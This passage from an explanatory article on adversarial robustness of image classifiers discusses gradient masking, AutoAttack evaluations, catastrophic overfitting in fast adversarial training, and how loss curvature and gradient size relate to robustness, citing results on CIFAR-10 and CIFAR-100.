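A defence can also appear to work through gradient masking, which prevents the attack from finding errors that still exist. In one form, the loss near the image is so jagged that its gradient does not point towards the nearest error; in another, the gradient disappears.

Multiplying all scores in the earlier example by ten raises the image's lead to 30 without moving the boundary. The factor 1 − p in the loss gradient is then about 10⁻¹³, and the computed gradient can round to exactly zero. If it does, PGD has no direction to follow, even though a misclassified input is still only 0.3 away.

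Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to reduce such mistakes. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. One PGD version replaces the usual loss with a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant.

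They tested 49 published networks without random components, and accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them. It was lower by more than ten percentage points for 13. The results for the methods discussed here, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, were:

| Network | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | 52.81% | 52.84% |
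| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Most of the robustness from CURE and all of that from LLR survived, so gradient masking does not explain these methods' success. Another defence's accuracy fell from 31.4% to 0%. LLR was the only method whose reported accuracy did not fall, probably because Qin and colleagues had already tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

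### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest link between bending and vulnerability comes from a failure of fast adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, changes every pixel value by ε in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. Training on FGSM examples is much faster than training on PGD examples, and at first it can make a network robust. But this robustness can disappear within one epoch, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting.

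*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one such collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the attacker's range. This fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradients at nearby points had become almost perpendicular.

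*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loss bends by varying the length of the FGSM step against a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy fell sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The decision boundary wraps around both the original image and the training example, leaving a misclassified region between them. FGSM jumps over this region, so training never corrects it, but PGD takes smaller steps and lands in it.

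Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises low alignment:

$$1-\cos\bigl(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\bigr),$$

where η is a random perturbation within the limit. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at any limit tested, up to 32/255, or during 200 epochs at a time. It took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because the penalty requires differentiating the gradient again. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this cost with a penalty called ELLE. It picks two points near the image and a third on the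 line between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value that a straight line through the other two would give. A version that adapts the strength of the penalty during training helps most at large limits.

GradAlign is better evidence about curvature than CURE or LLR, because it regularizes the cosine between gradients, which stays the same when all the gradients shrink. But the network also trains on adversarial examples. Straightening the loss ensures that FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation, and training on that perturbation can then make the network robust. GradAlign therefore shows that near-linearity makes FGSM training reliable, but not how much robustness near-linearity would produce alone.

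Other remedies do not penalise curvature. At 8/255, shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.4% for the full step, when training stopped before any collapse. Adding a random starting point gave 45.6%, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute this gain also to shorter perturbations rather than to the randomness. Teymourian and colleagues instead adapt the step size to how much the gradient changes between the start and end of the attack. They found that the gradients at these two points began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD did, so their alignment is a useful early warning.

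Some newer explanations give curvature a smaller role. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger instead of the image's contents. The FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label and can help reveal it, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. In both cases, the curvature could be a symptom of what the network has learned, though it would still explain why FGSM misses the errors.

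GradAlign does not prevent the slower overfitting that is common in adversarially trained networks, but *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that smoother activation functions largely prevent it. This is further evidence that smoothness helps adversarial training, but again it does not show that smoothness can replace adversarial training.

### Networks with low curvature and steep gradients

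Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came closer to reducing curvature alone. They divide the largest absolute curvature of the loss by the length of its gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change this normalised curvature, so a network cannot lower it just by scaling the loss down.

Their method limits the curvature and slope of each layer, which together limit the curvature of the whole network. They replaced ReLU with a smooth function,

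$$s(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2},$$

and penalised β. A large β makes the function almost as sharp as a ReLU, while a β near zero makes it almost a straight line. They also prevented the linear layers from magnifying changes and limited how much batch normalisation could do so.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns show accuracy under PGD with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 and 0.2.

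| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Unaltered | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Smooth neurons and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
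| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalised curvature to about a quarter hardly improved robustness when the gradient stayed large, but halving the gradient improved robustness greatly. CURE and the simple gradient penalty produced the same average gradient length and almost the same robustness, which suggests that CURE works largely by reducing the gradient.

Curvature still made a difference once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature method to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for perturbations of length 0.1 and by 4.6 for those of length 0.2, even though the average gradient was slightly longer. The quadratic model predicts this pattern because its curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

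But the same model greatly overestimates the effect of curvature alone. With the networks' average gradients and curvatures and c = 0.69, the formula gives a distance of 0.012 for the ordinary network and 0.021 for the low-curvature one, an increase of two-thirds. Interpolating between the measured accuracies suggests an increase of only about 5%. This may be partly because the ordinary network's neurons approximated ReLUs so closely that its gradient changed abruptly over tiny distances. Curvature can then be very large at a single point without staying large over the length of an attack. Individual images can also differ greatly from the average.

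Normalised curvature does not completely separate bending from steepness either. When the lead is a straight line with slope s, the normalised curvature of the loss is ps. In the flat-boundary example it is 9.5, and halving all the scores lowers it to 4.1. Measuring the curvature of the boundary as well would have made the experiment more convincing.

### Flat losses around wrong answers

A flat loss around a point means the network's answer there is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Adversarial examples can also lie in flat regions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) describes an attack that searches for broad, flat peaks of the loss instead of narrow ones. The adversarial examples it finds fool other networks more often. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that a newer attack finds even flatter peaks and that its examples transfer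 better to other networks.

Because both attacks select for flatness, they show that adversarial examples can lie in flat regions, but not that they typically do. Such examples are still a problem for any defence that measures flatness only at the image, because the loss could be nearly flat around both the image and an adversarial example but steep between them. LLR guards against this by searching the attacker's whole range of perturbations for places where the loss is not linear.

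This flatness concerns changes to the image, whereas *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) studies how flat the loss is when the network's weights change. Flatter minima in that sense tend to go with better robustness on new images, but flatness in the weights does not measure how the loss changes around an image when the weights are fixed.

### Reshaping the classes inside the network

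*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to change the geometry of a network's internal representations. It trains the network one layer at a time. Each layer has to keep the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen target while producing output that helps a fixed random classifier predict the labels. On MNIST and a small greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks kept more accuracy than conventionally trained ones as FGSM perturbations or random noise increased, and deeper layers did better than shallow ones.

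These tests are too weak to establish robustness. After catastrophic overfitting, a network can be 87% accurate under FGSM and 0% accurate under PGD. The layers also use neurons whose output levels off for large inputs, which can make gradients vanish, so the method needs an evaluation with AutoAttack. The penalty compares only the representations of training images, so it does not directly limit how far a small step off the data manifold can move a representation.

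In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured bending along paths that stay close to the data manifold. They fed the frames of natural videos into image classifiers and computed the angle between successive changes in a layer's output. The path through the final representation was straighter than the path through pixel space in most adversarially trained classifiers, and more curved in classifiers without adversarial training. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, straighter paths correlated with higher accuracy under attack.

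Under the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training should make the boundary bend more sharply along the manifold. Straighter representations make that less likely but do not rule it out, because the boundary could bend in directions that natural videos do not follow. The result is also only a correlation. Networks that resisted image corruptions such as blur and noise did not straighten the videos in this way.

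### Necessity, sufficiency and gradient size

Low curvature does guarantee robustness when the lead is also large compared with its slope. Let g now be the length of the lead's gradient at an image, and suppose that this gradient can change by at most M per unit of distance anywhere. A step of length t then lowers the lead by at most gt + Mt²/2, so no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{2F}{g+\sqrt{g^2+2MF}}$$

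can change the label. Unlike the estimate from the loss, this is a proof, and multiplying all scores by a constant does not affect it. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes limits on curvature layer by layer, uses them to certify such distances, and proposes penalising them during training.

For a lead of 3 and a slope of 10, the guaranteed distance is 0.16 if M is 100 and 0.3 if M is zero. Once M is zero, further flattening cannot raise the distance, but reducing the slope to 2 would raise it to 1.5 if the lead stayed at 3. Flattening can therefore raise the guaranteed distance only as far as the ratio of lead to slope, so making a network robust also requires increasing that ratio.

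Srinivas and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on how much the loss can change. It shows that a small gradient and low curvature are together enough for robustness, but it doesn't prove their claim that low curvature is also necessary. A sharp bend halfway between two well-separated classes does no harm, because no small perturbation reaches it. Bends within the attacker's range matter more, but even there a very small ripple can have high curvature without changing any label. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments with a simple network in which high local linearity seemed to be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but was not necessary.

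In practice, small gradients and low curvature usually occur together. Every network in the CIFAR-100 comparison that kept more than 60% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.1 had a small gradient and less than half the normalised curvature of the ordinary network. The comparison therefore can't show whether a network with a small gradient could be robust despite strong curvature nearby. To separate the effects, researchers would have to vary the boundary's curvature while holding the ratio of lead to slope fixed, and check the result with attacks that don't depend on the size of the loss gradient.
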